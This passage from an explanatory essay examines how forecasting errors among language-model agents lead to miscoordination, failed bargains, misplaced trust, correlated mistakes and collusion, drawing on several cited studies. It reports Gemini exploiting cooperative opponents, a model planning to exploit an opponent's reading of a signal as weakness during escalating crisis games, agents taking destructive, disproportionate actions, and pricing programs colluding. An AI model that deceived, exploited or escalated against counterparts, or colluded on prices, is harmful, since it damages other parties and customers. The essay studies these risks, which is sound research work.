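The pattern was similar in other tasks. When two agents had to get past each other on a small grid with a limit of 30 steps, pairs one level apart took 6 to 8 steps on average, while other pairs took 23 to 30. In a simulated kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, and the rest averaged 84 to 100.

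This is the clearest experimental evidence that wrong forecasts can ruin a joint result, because the agents received the forecast in their instructions before they chose a move. However, the agents could not change their level, so they repeated the same mistake all game. Mu and colleagues also built an agent that tracks which level has best predicted its partner and acts on that level's next prediction. They report that it coordinated well with different types of partner. Wrong forecasts should therefore do less harm than these results suggest when an agent can learn from its mistakes.

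### When no deal satisfies both sides

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 between them. If they can't agree, they fight, for example through a lawsuit or a price war. The winner takes everything, and each side pays 10 for the fight. If both know that their chances of winning are even, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would accept any split that gives each side at least 40.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting for all of it. One side puts its chance of winning at 65% and the other puts its own at 60%, so the first expects 55 from a fight and the second expects 50. Together they demand at least 105, so no split of 100 satisfies both. They fight, and if their chances are actually even, each ends up with 40 on average.

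This follows from a model by Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Let the prize be worth 1, let p and r be the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be their costs of fighting. The first side accepts no less than p − c₁ and the second no less than r − c₂. A deal is possible only if these demands add up to no more than 1:

(p − c₁) + (r − c₂) ≤ 1

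which is the same as

p + r − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂

The left side of the second formula is the two parties' combined overconfidence, because their true chances of winning add up to 1. The right side is the total cost of a fight. In the example, combined overconfidence is 0.25 and the cost is 0.20, so no deal is possible. The lower this cost, the less overconfidence it takes to rule out a deal.

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were 73% confident of winning after the first round. If two agents were equally confident of winning a fight over a prize worth 100, each would expect to win 73, so they could reach a deal only if fighting would reduce their combined payoff by at least 46. But models may be less confident about fights than about debates, and nobody seems to have tested this.

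Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia made no real concessions in the negotiations because it expected Japan to settle for less.

Fearon argues that overconfidence alone doesn't explain why rational leaders go to war. Rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, and if their information differs, sharing it could spare both sides a fight. He thinks sharing fails because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. *War Is in the Error Term* responds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides whether a particular dispute ends in war.

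Language models need not be rational in Fearon's sense, so overconfidence alone could prevent a deal between them. His argument still explains why two agents might not be able to correct their estimates by talking.

Two sides can also agree on their chances of winning and still fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. It estimates the other side's losses from fighting at 20, when they would really be 10. It expects the other side to accept anything above 30, so it demands 69. The other side expects 40 from a fight, so it refuses the remaining 31.

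Even an accurate forecast doesn't always prevent a fight. Suppose the agent correctly believes that 80% of its opponents would lose 20 in a fight and the rest would lose 10. All of them would accept a demand of 60. If it demands just under 70, four in five would accept and the rest would fight, which gives the agent about 64 on average. An agent that maximises its average earnings will therefore make the higher demand, and one in five negotiations will end in a fight. Hammond and colleagues point out that failures like this stem from incentives, so more capable AI may not solve them. They also warn that an agent trained to negotiate with too narrow a range of opponents could become dangerously overconfident.

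### Trusting the wrong agent

An agent that expects too much goodwill can lose money to a selfish partner. In the version of the trust game described earlier, the experimenters triple whatever the first player sends. If an agent sends $10 and expects half of the $30 back, it expects a profit of $5. If its partner returns only a fifth, the agent loses $4 and the partner keeps $24.

*AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved "catastrophic in hostile environments", while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. The results do not show whether the exploited models forecast their opponents' behaviour wrongly or simply preferred to cooperate.

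In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in all three games tested. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, it was very likely to cooperate after seeing the first player do so. By then it had nothing left to forecast and could have earned more by defecting. Optimism about the other player therefore can't be the whole reason it cooperates, and better forecasts would not fully protect it.

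Excessive suspicion can also cause harm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single defection, even when the other player returned to cooperation. If these moves were best responses, GPT-4 was treating one defection as reliable evidence of the opponent's later behaviour. One accident or misunderstanding can permanently end cooperation with such a player.

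### Many agents with the same bias

Leading models are so expensive to develop that few companies can afford it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models. The agents would then share weaknesses and biases, and their errors would not cancel out as independent errors do. If individual forecasts have no bias on average across situations, the typical error of a group's average forecast is

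σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ is the typical error of one agent, n is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Suppose each of 100 agents is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average forecast is off by only about 1 point. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding a million more agents would barely reduce that error.

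Shared errors can also lead all the agents to make the same move. Suppose 100 agents are deciding whether to enter a market that has room for 50. If their errors are independent, and each is as likely to overestimate the competition as to underestimate it, about half will enter. If they all run on one model that predicts 40 entrants, all 100 will enter. If the model predicts 60, none will. Both predictions turn out wrong because all the agents act on them, unlike in the stag hunt, where agents that all expect the others not to cooperate won't cooperate either, which makes the forecast correct.

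In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which Hammond and colleagues discuss, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues note that programs with similar strategies can all respond to the same signal by selling at once, and that the problem could get worse if a few AI models made decisions for a vast number of traders. The crash illustrates the risk of similar agents acting together, but it is not evidence that the trading programs misjudged one another.

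Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models as one remedy, but their own driving experiment shows that variety can cause miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. When the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy may have followed its own rule without forecasting what the other would do.

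Similarity between two agents is a disadvantage when a task requires them to do different things. Two copies with the same instructions will often reason to the same depth, and in the experiment by Mu and colleagues, pairs at the same level of reasoning always failed the game of A and B. Similarity can also help, since similar models may find it easier to predict each other, and copies can have a reason to cooperate because their policies are correlated.

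### Do forecasts cause the failures?

To show that a forecasting error harms a group, researchers have to change an agent's forecast, keep everything else the same and measure the group's result. Few experiments with language models come close to doing this.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in a stag hunt played by groups of identical agents. In the main version, at least three of five agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. The agents chose in turn, and each could see what the earlier ones had reported. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, and the other agents saw only the reversed choices.

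The group succeeded 97% of the time when the simulator reversed one in five agents' choices, but only 12% of the time when it reversed four in five. The reversals themselves, rather than the agents' forecasts, caused most of this drop. If all five agents choose the stag and the simulator reverses four of them, only one agent is left hunting it. If the agents' original choices had counted, the group would still have succeeded 78% of the time.

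The agents whose choices were left alone became less likely to choose the stag as the simulator reversed more of the others' choices. Their chance of choosing it was about 50 percentage points higher when all earlier reports were for the stag than when none were. A simple rule that estimated the others' cooperation from these reports and then applied the stag hunt's threshold matched 83% of the choices. We would expect these results if the agents acted on forecasts, but the researchers did not measure any forecasts.

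The experiment also doesn't test wrong forecasts, because the reversed choices determined the outcome. An agent that saw many reports of hares and expected the hunt to fail was often right. A better test, which the researchers leave for future work, would falsify the reports without changing the real choices.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The researchers prompt agents to expect that the opponent may follow a particular cooperative strategy, then count how often both players' moves match it. But the prompt also describes the strategy in detail, so any rise in cooperation could come from the new forecast or from the suggestion of what to do.

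*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites a study in which social influence by language models steered groups towards cooperation. That influence changed both beliefs and incentives, so the effect of the beliefs alone is unclear.

Evidence from deployed systems is even more limited. The closest comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which concludes from case studies that agents' unreliable understanding of what others think and want contributed to destructive and disproportionate actions. Understanding what others think and want involves much more than forecasting their next move, and case studies can't show whether a better forecast would have prevented the damage.

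*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical but more ordinary failure, in which one agent has a tool that another needs, but neither realises that they should work together, so the task stalls. Anthropic's bike sale was real, but we don't know whether a worse forecast caused the lower price.

For now, the claim that forecasting errors harm groups of deployed AI agents rests on theory and simulation. Real failures of simpler programs don't settle the question either. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. A program can cause this by following a fixed rule, without forecasting what its rival will do.

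### Can better forecasts make things worse?

More accurate forecasts help an agent achieve its goals, whether or not those goals benefit others. Cuhel and colleagues developed a method for predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios from its behaviour in 5 to 10 others. On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour in the new scenarios. The researchers present the method as a way to assess risks before deployment, but a competitor could also use it to identify agents that are easy to exploit.

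Deception also requires a forecast, because the deceiver has to predict what the other side will conclude. In the nuclear crisis games in *AI Arms and Influence*, one model wrote that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Conflict in the games escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said, which casts doubt on the idea that conflict becomes less likely when each side can trust what the other announces. Threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance, so believing a threat may have given the other side a reason to respond more strongly.

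Better forecasts could also help sellers to collude. Suppose two sellers face the payoffs of a stag hunt: each earns 4 if both charge a high price, 3 if it charges a low price, and 0 if it alone charges a high price. A seller will then charge the high price only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. If the true probability is 80%, correcting a forecast of 70% leads the seller to switch to the high price, which raises both sellers' expected earnings at their customers' expense.

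Pricing programs may already collude without language models. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, the programs raised profit margins by 28%. According to the study, this is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude, but the study doesn't show that they did so by forecasting each other's prices.

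Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as AI improves because some agents gain from them. But they note that AI systems could be better than people at avoiding unnecessary escalation if they can weigh more information and judge their own uncertainty well.

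Some errors are useful. Suppose the partner in the original stag hunt cooperates only 70% of the time, but the player forecasts 80% and hunts the stag. This lowers the player's average payoff by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 2.8, so correcting the forecast would leave the pair much worse off. But if the partner never cooperates, the same forecast lowers the player's payoff by 3 every round and doesn't help the partner.
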